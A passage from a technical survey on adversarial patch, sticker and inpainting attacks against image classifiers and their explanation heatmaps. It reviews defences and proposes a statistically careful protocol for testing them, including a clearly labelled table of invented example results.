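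ConvNeXt-V2-large had no norm-bounded robustness, yet its average accuracy of 19% was higher than that of either trained ResNet. Carlini's group had predicted that a model without this robustness would almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. The result weakens that prediction but does not refute it, because 19% is still poor.

Norm-bounded training with a larger radius can make a network less robust to other attacks. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. For each attack, they scored a network relative to one trained against that attack, which would score about 100. Raising the $l_\infty$ training radius from 4 to 32 brightness levels raised the score against $l_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. The average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that testing only with $l_\infty$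 attacks would have missed.

### Eyeglasses, stickers and a car

None of those effects is a patch or a physical object. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) simulated two attacks that people had carried out with real objects. In one, patterned eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of a picture of a face and made a network misidentify the wearer. In the other, stickers made a network misread stop signs.

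Even the best variant of adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ limit had under 40% accuracy against strong eyeglass attacks on face recognition, and under 50% on the stop signs. With randomized smoothing, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the faces but stayed slightly above 60% on the signs.

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. On faces with an $l_\infty$ change of up to 8/255, accuracy was 0% for an undefended network and about 74% for one trained against such changes. With an $l_2$ change of 3, accuracy was 3% without smoothing and 83% with it. Much of this resistance disappeared when the attacker used glasses or stickers.

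In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result for networks that estimate how far away each part of a scene is. They pasted a car into street scenes, altered it to make it seem farther away, and trained the networks to resist such changes. One kind of training let at most one tenth of the pixels change (an $l_0$ limit), and another let each value change by at most 0.1 (an $l_\infty$ limit). The table gives the average error, in metres, that each attack caused in the network Monodepth2.

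| Attack | No defence | l_0 training | l_infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| l_0, a tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| l_0, a third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| l_infinity, 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |

The choice of norm made a large difference when scattered pixels changed, but almost none against the patch. On a second network, $l_0$ and $l_\infty$ training both cut the patch error from 0.70 to 0.46 metres. Cheng and colleagues also tried two other ways of training Monodepth2 to predict the right depth, and with both, $l_\infty$ training did better than $l_0$ training against the patch. In one of these cases, $l_0$ training raised the error to 6.40 metres, more than twice the error without a defence. The study therefore doesn't show that $l_0$ training protects better against patches, even though an $l_0$ limit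 looks like a natural match for them.

It is harder to explain why $l_\infty$ training helped so much here but so little with the eyeglasses. It may be because Cheng and colleagues confined the training noise to the car and varied the car's distance and angle, so even their $l_\infty$ training involved a localized attack. The difference in task, estimating distance rather than recognizing faces, may also matter. A larger radius isn't the reason, since Wu and colleagues also tried one of 32/255, or about 0.125.

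Cheng and colleagues also drove a car with a printed patch on its rear. The undefended network's depth map had a hole where the patch was, and the hardened network's map did not. They show this in pictures and give no measurements.

### Training with covered regions

Wu and colleagues' own defence trains the network on the kind of change it will face. For every training picture, the search for a bad case has two stages:

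1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the picture and find the position where it hurts the classification most.
2. Keep the rectangle there and search for the pixel values inside it that increase the loss most.

The network then learns to give the right label for the altered picture. Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tries only a few where the gradient is large. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign.

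On the stop signs, accuracy under strong sticker attacks was over 90% with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. The network still recognized every unaltered stop sign. The test set had only 40 signs, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. On faces, the defence also worked against patches covering 20% of the picture, twice the area used in training. The same training also improved resistance to eyeglass frames, so the rectangle used in training evidently doesn't have to match the shape of the attack.

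This could also make explanations more reliable. A network that has to recognize a face with any tenth of it covered can't depend on a single spot, and an attacker who can't change the label can't carry out a dual attack. The heatmap would probably spread over more of the face, which might look less precise even if it were correct. Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these effects on heatmaps are conjecture.

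Nothing in the training keeps the heatmap in place, however. Suppose a network's margin for "dog" over the next class is

$$M = d + z\,g$$

where $d = 1$ is the evidence from the dog, $g = 0.5$ is the brightness of the grass, and $z$, between 0 and 1, measures a pattern in the corner. The margin lies between 1 and 1.5 whatever the attacker puts in the corner, so no patch there can change the label. But the gradient with respect to the grass is $z$. Without the pattern, the grass gets no heat. With the full pattern, the gradients for the dog, the corner and the grass are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the grass gets 40% of the heat. This network is perfectly robust in its prediction and still open to a prediction-preserving attack.

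### Certificates against patches

The same example applies to defences that prove a patch can't change the label. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) briefly describes two. PatchGuard runs a network several times on smaller regions of the picture to produce one certified output, which takes a lot of computation. DetectorGuard compares an object detector with a classifier whose features each depend on only a small part of the picture. If the two disagree, it raises an alert and a person has to decide what to do. An attacker who moves the heatmap but leaves the detected objects alone would not cause a disagreement, so DetectorGuard would not raise an alert.

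A simple version of such a certificate counts votes. The network classifies a picture 224 pixels wide from a vertical band of 20 columns, with everything else masked. It does this once for each starting column, wrapping around at the edge, which gives 224 votes. A patch 64 columns wide overlaps 64 + 20 − 1 = 83 bands. At worst, the attacker moves all 83 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 166. A class with at least 196 votes leads by at least 168, so no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pixels are.

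The certificate covers the label, but a similar counting argument could protect a heatmap. Suppose the system computes a heatmap for each band and gives every pixel its average score over the 20 bands that contain it. Two columns share a band only if they are fewer than 20 columns apart. The patch can therefore affect only its own 64 columns and 19 more on each side, and the scores in the other 122 columns can't change. An $l_2$ certificate with a radius of 0.10 gives no such guarantee for a patch of this size.

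The guarantee would have drawbacks. It applies to the raw scores, and scaling the heatmap to sum to one would let the patch affect every pixel again. The heatmap would also explain a system that never processes more than 20 columns at once. If a sign is recognizable mainly by its outline, no single band contains that outline, so the heatmap can't show it.

### Cleaning the picture first

Another option is to remove the attack before the picture reaches the classifier. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the standard diffusion-based method is DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, and the denoising brings the picture back closer to a natural photograph.

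Cleaning a picture with diffusion noise works better against faint changes than against patches. In the diffusion formula, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.33 relative to the picture. This is more than ten times a change of 8/255, but less than the contrast of a patch that differs from its background by 0.5. The patch is also a solid block, so it is easy to make out under the noise. Noise strong enough to hide it would also hide a real object, such as a dog, of the same size and contrast. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) likewise lists large changes among the weaknesses of cleaning with Gaussian noise.

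An inpainted scene already looks like a natural photograph, so a diffusion-based cleaner has little to correct. The 2026 survey lists a diffusion-based attack that reportedly still works after DiffPure and JPEG compression. It also reports that adaptive attacks have broken diffusion cleaning by using gradients computed through the whole denoising process.

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no cleaning method that anyone had evaluated against attacks on explanations. They expected cleaning to carry over, because these attacks need changes at least as large as those that flip labels. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an evaluation since.

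Their expectation may not hold, because small errors left over from cleaning could change a heatmap even when the label survives. Ghorbani's group found that even faint random noise can change which pixels rank highest. Cleaning also leaves larger errors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that it rarely restores the original response and more often suppresses or redirects the attacker's change. Diffusion cleaners also markedly changed pictures that nobody had attacked. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that diffusion models tend to produce pictures similar to their training data, so an unusual picture that the classifier gets right is more likely to be misclassified after cleaning. In a medical scan, the unusual detail may be what the heatmap should show.

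The developer also has to choose which picture to explain. Let $c$ be the cleaner and $f$ the class score. One option is the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned picture, which shows what the classifier responded to. The other traces the gradient back to the picture that the camera delivered:

$$\nabla (f\circ c)(x) = J_c(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f\big(c(x)\big)$$

Here the matrix $J_c$ describes how each cleaned pixel responds to each original one. Suppose the cleaner replaces one pixel with the average of its left and right neighbours, and the classifier uses only that pixel. The first map puts all the heat on the replaced pixel, while the second puts half on each neighbour and none on the replaced pixel. Both are correct, because the first shows the classifier's sensitivity to the cleaned pixels and the second shows its sensitivity to the original ones. Drawing the first map over the original photograph,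 however, would highlight content that the classifier never saw.

### Finding the patch with a heatmap

Cleaning only the suspicious parts of a picture would preserve more of it. *MSID* (Popovici, 2025) divides the picture into small regions at several scales, covers them to see which affect the prediction most, repaints those with a diffusion model, and smooths away the traces. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of norm-bounded attacks, it improved accuracy over earlier cleaning methods by up to 5.42 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10.75 on ImageNet. The other attacks tested included warping and recolouring, but no patches.

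The regions that most affect a prediction are often the ones that should affect it. In an unaltered photograph of a dog, the method may repaint the dog's head. If the new head still looks like a dog's, the classifier still labels the image correctly, as it usually did on CIFAR-10 (90.86% accuracy without an attack). But the heatmap would highlight pixels that the diffusion model generated. On a chest X-ray, the repainting could remove the shadow that led to the diagnosis, and a doctor could not tell from the heatmap that it had been there.

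*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the network's interpretability, in this case to guide a diffusion cleaner that applies different amounts of noise. Februus, a backdoor defence, uses Grad-CAM to find the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks on explanations can bypass it, because a defence that locates patches by saliency is only as reliable as the explanation it uses. Hidden patches like those Subramanya's group built might also get past a Grad-CAM search. A search that covers regions, like Popovici's, might work better, since those patches were less well hidden from occlusion maps.

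Mu's own defence, ADAV, reduces this dependence by not starting with a heatmap. It protects an object detector in a self-driving car against patches that make objects disappear:

1. Compare the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. A sudden large difference suggests a patch.
2. If the difference is large, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels of the current picture.
3. Add up the gradient in squares of 20 by 20 pixels, and paint over the squares whose totals are unusually high.

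Mu added simulated moving patches to 100 driving videos. The patches lowered the detector's score on a standard 0-to-1 measure from 0.46 to 0.22, and the ADAV defence raised it to 0.36. On clean video, the detector scored 0.44 with ADAV. ADAV's first step caught 95% of the frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a small one.

The patches were built to make objects disappear, with no attempt to keep their own gradients low, so the tests do not show how ADAV would handle a patch designed to do both. Keeping the gradients low might be harder than hiding from Grad-CAM, because the gradient explains a difference between two moments and the attacker may not control the earlier one. But ADAV stores the output of every frame that passes the first step and compares later frames with it. A patch on a sign looks small at first and grows as the car approaches, so if ADAV misses it early,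 it could end up comparing later frames with an output the patch has already altered.

Painting over a patch may restore the prediction, but it also removes the patch from any heatmap computed afterwards. The restored prediction helps a driver, but an investigator who wants to know why the car nearly failed to detect a pedestrian also needs the original frame and its heatmap.

### Combining explanations

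The last defence averages the explanations from several methods. Noppel and Wressnegger report that this average is harder to attack than a single method's explanation, because an attack on one method generally does not transfer to others. Attacks can still transfer between related methods, or when the attacker aims for it.

Averaging heatmaps from several explanation methods limits what an attacker can do by manipulating one of them. If every heatmap is non-negative and sums to one, moving all the heat in one of $n$ maps changes the average by at most $2/n$ in $l_1$. With four maps, that is 0.5, or a quarter of the heat. The limit also holds for free-form attacks, since it doesn't depend on how the picture changed. But it assumes that the other three maps stay the same, and a patch that changes the network's internal computation may alter all four. An attacker who knows the methods can also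 search for a change that manipulates all of them.

Averaging Grad-CAM with occlusion maps might help reveal the hidden patches on GAIN, the network trained on object outlines. Grad-CAM put 3.2% of its heat on the patches and the occlusion maps put 31.6%, so the average would put 17.4% there, about twice the patch's share of the picture. This would help a user who doesn't know which method the attacker targeted, because the patch would be more visible than in Grad-CAM alone. However, it would be less visible than in the occlusion map alone, which was the correct one.

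Showing the maps side by side would avoid this dilution, and a large disagreement between them could serve as a warning. But explanation methods often disagree even on unaltered pictures, as in the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite. The warning threshold would therefore need to be set using unaltered pictures, and a low threshold would produce many false alarms. Averaging methods that disagree this much can also produce a map that matches none of them, which makes it hard to say what the combined map explains.

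## How to test explanations against free-form attacks

Few tests of defences against free-form attacks checked the heatmap. In their 2023 survey of the field, Baniecki and Biecek called for benchmarks of attacks on explanations and described attacks designed to get around an explanation's defence as unexplored. A tester can build a protocol from methods developed separately for attacks on labels, for printed objects and for comparing explanation methods.

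### What the attacker may do

A free-form attack has no radius, so the tester has to limit it in other ways, starting with the goal. The attacker may want to change the heatmap, the label or both, and each goal needs its own test because a defence against one can help an attacker pursuing another. If the goal is a particular false heatmap, some input must be able to produce it, because failing to reach an impossible target is no evidence that the defence works. Noppel and Wressnegger note that certain maps, such as one with no relevance anywhere, may be impossible, and they suggest using the heatmap of another real picture as the target.

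Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every picture qualifies, but a fixed secret vector added to the output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The tester also has to say which region or object the attacker may change, and who picks the position of the change. An attacker who can try every spot on a road sign is stronger than one who must use the top-left corner. If the attack has to look realistic, the tester must specify to whom and in what situation, since a driver who passes a sign in two seconds will miss a sticker that an investigator would find on a saved frame.

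The last limit is the attacker's budget, which is the number of gradient steps, queries, candidate fillings or printed objects they get. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps as a check. If the attack then succeeds more often, the budget rather than the defence had been limiting it.

### A scale for each kind of attack

Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel is usually a large change in any $l_p$ norm, though people barely notice it. Each kind of attack therefore needs its own scale.

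For patches, a better scale is the share of the object that the patch covers. A sticker on a sign fills far fewer pixels from 40 metres than from 10, but it covers the same share of the sign. The tester increases this share step by step and plots the attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues advise extending such curves until the attack always succeeds, to expose faulty attacks. An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can swap in a different photograph, so an attack on the label that fails even then must contain an error. For heatmaps, the energy ratio is comparable only between patches of the same size in the same place, because a patch that covers the whole picture receives all the heat whatever its contents.

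Inpainting edits need two scales because the size of the edited area doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed. Turning the 3 on a speed limit sign into an 8 alters few pixels but changes the correct label, while repainting the whole sky may change nothing relevant to the label. The tester can record both the edited area and whether the edit touched the evidence for the label, something related to it, or neither. People have to make that second judgement, ideally before they see the model's output.

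For a printed object, the natural scale is the range of views in which it works. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call this range the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, $\Theta$ is the set of views under test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds from that view. In practice they sorted views by distance and angle and reported a success rate for each group, but they measured only labels. A test of explanations needs a second envelope for the heatmap, and a dual attack works from the views that lie in both envelopes.

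### Finding the right explanation

Inpainting can change what the correct explanation is, so the original picture's heatmap is not always a fair reference. Each of the four substitutes has a weakness.

One is to plant the cause. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of similar-looking birds. They first reassigned the labels, keeping each with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then added a mark, such as a watermark, to every picture in one of the new classes. A model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most

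$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$ the birds carry no information about the label, so a model with 95% accuracy must use the mark. Over 100 training runs with five kinds of mark, 70% of the models passed 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods consistently put nearly all its attribution on the marked region. SHAP, which divides the score among the features by a rule from game theory, did best. On average it put 69% of the attribution on regions that covered 40% of the picture.

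Planting works only if the tester marks out the right region. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom. The model may recognize the second class by the empty top edge, so a heatmap can be correct to highlight that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every place where a mark could appear in the region. The main weakness of planting is that it tests a specially trained model, whose heatmaps may resist attack better or worse than those of the model the developer wants to use.

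Relabelling is also necessary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A tester who assumed that it used both would have marked a correct heatmap as wrong. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, assumes only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. Zhou and colleagues object that even this assumption can fail, since a model that recognizes backgrounds may ignore a foreground object that always appears with them.

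Zhang and colleagues avoid training altogether and set the weights by hand. Their network counts the pixels of each of several colours and returns the most common one. To detect the colour $(R,G,B)$ in a pixel with values $(r,g,b)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 for any other whole number, so $C$ is 1 only when all three match. Every pixel of a listed colour counts equally, which determines the correct heatmap. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. Its designers use it only as a sanity check. An explanation method that fails on it doesn't work on all networks, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained one.

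This detector is also a poor test of norm-bounded robustness. Changing one colour value by a single brightness level turns $C$ from 1 to 0, so an attacker with a radius of 1/255 could make the network ignore every coloured pixel, and the correct heatmap would change too. A tester would first have to build a detector that tolerates small colour changes.

Human-marked evidence is easier to get. People outline the part of the image that shows the sign means "stop", and the tester measures how much of the heatmap's highlighting falls inside the outline. But a model can reach the same answer as a person for different reasons, such as a watermark on a scan instead of the tumour. A heatmap can therefore match the outline and look plausible without correctly showing what the model used.

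The remaining option is to compute a fresh explanation of the edited picture and check it by removing features. If the heatmap is right, covering its hottest pixels should lower the class score much more than covering the same number of random ones. This test works on the developer's own model, but it can go wrong in two ways. First, if either the shape or the lettering of a stop sign is enough for a high score, covering only one of them changes nothing, so the tester also has to cover both together. Zhou and colleagues note this problem for features that can replace each other. Second, the cover itself may affect the score. When Zhang and colleagues added parts to their network that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, removal tests became unreliable.

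A tester can use the planted models to measure how often the removal check is wrong, then use the check to evaluate the model that the developer will use.

### Scoring the label and the heatmap together

Each trial has four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | the attack failed | a reader gets a false reason for a correct label |
| Label wrong | the heatmap can help a reader find the cause | a reader gets a wrong label and a false reason |

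"Right" means correct for the edited picture. Dual attacks and explanation-preserving attacks are both designed to produce the result in the bottom right cell, so the tester should also record whether the heatmap moved to tell them apart.

Separate error rates for labels and heatmaps would hide how often both are wrong in the same trial. Suppose an attack produces 30 wrong labels and 30 wrong heatmaps in 100 trials. Both rates are 30% whether the errors always coincide or never do, but an investigator can trust the heatmap of every misread sign if they never coincide, and of none if they always do.

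Some attacks may leave no usable explanation. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) that explanations should be available in all cases and in reasonable time, because an attacker can submit inputs that corrupt or slow down the computation. For example, an attack might push every Grad-CAM value below zero, so that the ReLU returns an empty map. The tester should count this as a wrong explanation and not exclude the image from the results.

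The score should cover several explanation methods, with the result for the attacked method first. Attacks rarely transfer between methods, so averaging the results of five methods would make an attack that ruins one of them look mild.

### Controls and human checks

Some failures happen without an attacker. A sign may be too far away to read, and any sticker may disturb a heatmap a little. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it and call the difference the attack gain. Tests of explanations also need a stricter control that puts an ordinary object of the same size in the same place. This could be a shop's sticker for a patch, or a single filling generated without selection for inpainting. The difference between the attack and this control shows what the attacker's optimization added.

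Selection creates another problem. Suppose the removal check wrongly rejects 1% of good heatmaps, and the attacker keeps the worst of 50 fillings. If the errors are independent, at least one good heatmap fails the check in

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

of the photographs. The check that decides the final score should therefore be different from the one that picked the filling.

Viewers need to say what each edited picture shows and whether they think anyone has edited it. They should say what it shows first, because searching for edits changes how people look at pictures. The set should also include untouched pictures. If viewers call 30% of the edited pictures suspicious but also 28% of the untouched ones, they have hardly noticed the edits. If viewers disagree about what a picture shows, the tester should set it aside, much as *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) excludes ambiguous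 pictures from its contest.

A third question is whether the false explanation changes the reader's decision. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 people gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged the tone of film reviews correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them. Vadillo and colleagues add a case in which a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis that the model would have corrected, but an attacker makes the model agree with the doctor. A test that uses only picture labels would miss this, so testers need to record the expert's own answer before showing the model's.

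### Attacks adapted to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and limited only by the threat model. If the developer later changes the defence, the attack has to change too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They conclude that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its defence.

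The same approach applies to heatmaps. The attacker may have to optimise through a step that cleans the image, or attack several explanation methods at once. If a detector flags inputs for which two heatmaps disagree, the attack also needs a loss term that keeps those heatmaps similar.

An attack can also fail because of a mistake in its code. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a model built to be vulnerable. For prediction-preserving patches, this could be the earlier network, whose heatmap moved to the grass even though no corner patch could change its label. They also suggest trying an attack that uses no gradients. If it works better than the gradient-based one, the defence has probably made the gradients useless without removing the weakness.

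When testers run several attacks, they should report the best one for each picture. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 pictures. An attacker who can use both succeeds on up to 80, but reporting only the attack with the best average would give 40. Testers who score the label and heatmap jointly have to take both from the same trial. Combining the wrong label from one attack with the wrong heatmap from another would count a double failure that no single trial produced.

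### An example with road signs

Suppose a developer trains a road-sign classifier with the Hessian penalty, which should keep its gradient heatmaps stable under changes of up to 4/255. The attacker knows the weights and the defence, and wants to make the heatmap wrong, whether or not the label changes. The attacker's other limits differ between the four attacks.

| Attack | May change | Realism limit | Budget | Scale |
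|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | every value, by up to 4/255 | none beyond the radius | 1,000 steps | radius |
| Patch | one square on the sign | none | 1,000 steps, any position | 1% to 20% of the sign |
| Inpainting | everything except the sign | most viewers miss the edit | 50 fillings | edited area and change in meaning |
| Printed sticker | one flat sticker on the sign | printable colours; drivers ignore it | 1,000 steps over simulated views, one print per drive | 5 to 50 metres, up to 60 degrees |

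To judge a heatmap, the tester divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, adds up the heat in each cell, and covers the five hottest cells. A search then looks for the five cells that lower the predicted class's score most when covered. The heatmap counts as wrong if covering its five hottest cells lowers the score by less than half as much as covering the five the search found. There are 1,906,884 possible sets of five cells, too many to try for every picture, so the search tries all 1,176 pairs, which catches evidence that either of two cells could supply alone, and then adds cells one at a time. The tester sets the threshold of one half beforehand on models with planted marks, and repeats the test with blurred and repainted covers.

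Tests with printed stickers need a scoring rule that covers a whole drive. The label counts as wrong if the system never identifies the sign correctly before the car passes it. The heatmap comes from the frame with the most confident prediction, which would probably be kept in a log. Every drive uses a newly optimized sticker, so the drives test the attack method rather than one lucky design.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show how a tester could report the results at one setting of each scale.

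| Test (invented results) | Trials | Both right | Only heatmap wrong | Only label wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 4/255 | 200 | 187 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Norm-bounded attack, 4/255 | 200 | 172 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Ordinary sticker pasted on 5% of the sign | 200 | 181 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial patch on 5% of the sign | 200 | 62 | 58 | 21 | 59 |
| Background repainted once | 200 | 176 | 17 | 6 | 1 |
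| Background repainted, worst of 50 | 200 | 121 | 61 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary printed sticker | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial printed sticker | 30 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In these results, the defence works against the norm-bounded attack, as its developer promised. That attack makes 8.5% of the heatmaps wrong, compared with 4.5% for noise. The patch makes 58.5% wrong, compared with 6% for an ordinary sticker. The patch also makes wrong labels harder to investigate, because 59 of the 80 come with a false heatmap, compared with 3 of 14 under the norm-bounded attack.

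The inpainting attack makes 35% of the heatmaps wrong, and most of those heatmaps accompany a correct label. The attack would look harmless in a test that checked only labels, because it makes the label wrong in just 9% of the pictures.

The printed adversarial stickers never changed the label, but they caused four wrong heatmaps, while the ordinary stickers caused one. This is only weak evidence that the adversarial stickers are more harmful, because if both kinds were equally harmful, the adversarial ones would still cause at least four of the five failures about 18% of the time.

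### What thirty trials can show

No wrong labels in 30 drives does not mean that the attack never works. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent drive, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%$$

To bring this limit below 1%, the tester would need 299 drives without a success.

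Real tests are often much smaller. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried known sign attacks on four commercial cars, testing 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and training model three times each. Two combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 in none, while the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. The researchers write that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results don't vary. But by the formula above, no successes in three runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%.

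Counting frames instead of drives makes a sample look larger than it is. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With $n$ videos of $m$ frames each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of frames in the same video, the number of independent trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten videos of 300 frames each, with $\rho=0.5$, provide about as much information as 20 independent trials, not 3,000. If the attack succeeds on none of the frames, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ from them and should count each video as one trial. Zero successes in ten videos is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, whereas zero in 3,000 independent frames would put the upper limit at 0.1%.

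An attack's success rate per frame can also be a misleading measure of its effect on the road. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had been visible for one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it for the whole approach in only 35% of drives, whereas a fake sign that is detected 10% of the time at each chance is detected at least once in 65% of drives.

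The rule for judging heatmaps depends on who reads them and how many frames they can see. If the system saves only one frame, the attacker has to falsify only that frame's heatmap, but when an investigator can go through the whole recording, one heatmap that highlights the sticker may reveal it.

### Simulation and real trials

Wang and colleagues say they could not make more than 30 attempts for each combination. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, only on sunny afternoons, and measured the light to keep conditions similar. Thirty attempts for each of the 30 combinations would have meant 900 runs instead of 90, still in only one kind of weather.

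Testing in a laboratory can save some of this work. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a set-up with life-sized cardboard figures, controlled lighting and patches shown on a screen. The tester can change patches without printing them, which makes comparisons fairer. The screen also removes the printer from the test, so the study drops the penalty for unprintable colours.

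Simulation takes even less work, but its results have to be checked against real photographs. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs of each. They also built a 3D model of every scene from other photographs, added the patch to the model and rendered it from the same camera positions. For comparison, they pasted a geometrically adjusted patch onto renderings of the clean scene. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the patch produced the attacker's label.

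| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Patch pasted onto the picture | Patch placed in the 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| all views | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The pasted patch was the least accurate stand-in for the real one at close range and steep angles, where it succeeded in 60% of pictures and the real one almost never did. The 3D scenes matched the overall success rate to within a percentage point, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.3% consistency. That figure overstates the simulation's accuracy, because errors at different distances cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the simulation overstated the attack's success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, so they restrict their later conclusions to shorter distances, although cars need to read signs from much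 farther away.

Matching success rates don't show that the same pictures failed, and the comparison covered only labels. A small rendering error could leave the label unchanged but alter which pixels rank highest. A tester would therefore have to compare heatmaps of matched real and rendered pictures, then use the simulation only at the distances and angles where the heatmaps agree. The simulation can search thousands of views for the worst ones, and testers can concentrate the expensive real trials on those.

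### Attacks that nobody has listed

Someone can always invent an attack that the tester did not run, which is a serious objection to any test of this kind. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the norm ball a "toy game" that is useful for basic research, and says a practical benchmark for more realistic situations would be one of the most valuable things the field could produce.

Part of the objection also applies to norm-bounded tests, since a failed search doesn't prove that the norm ball contains no successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that even a certificate covers only the images for which it was computed. Any list of attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on the attacker's success.

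Testers can make that minimum more informative by withholding some kinds of attack from the developer, as the benchmark of unforeseen adversaries does. They can also let other people search for attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* proposes a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any picture that human judges find unambiguous. The model may abstain, but one confident mistake breaks the defence. A contest for explanations could work the same way, with "no reliable explanation" as a permitted answer. A system that always gave this answer would never lose, so the organizers would also have to count how often it abstains on ordinary pictures.

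Nobody can test every attack, so testers should choose attacks based on what a real attacker would do. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether an attacker would choose an adversarial change over other ways of reaching the same goal. A person who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag. A false heatmap makes more sense for someone who expects an investigation afterwards, so tests for that case should start with the frames and heatmaps an investigator would see.

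The developer can also replace "robust to free-form attacks", which has no boundary that a tester could check, with a narrower claim, such as "no sticker covering up to 5% of the sign can move more than a fifth of the heat". This claim doesn't cover paint or lighting, but it applies to every sticker up to that size, including designs nobody has invented yet, and a single counterexample would refute it.
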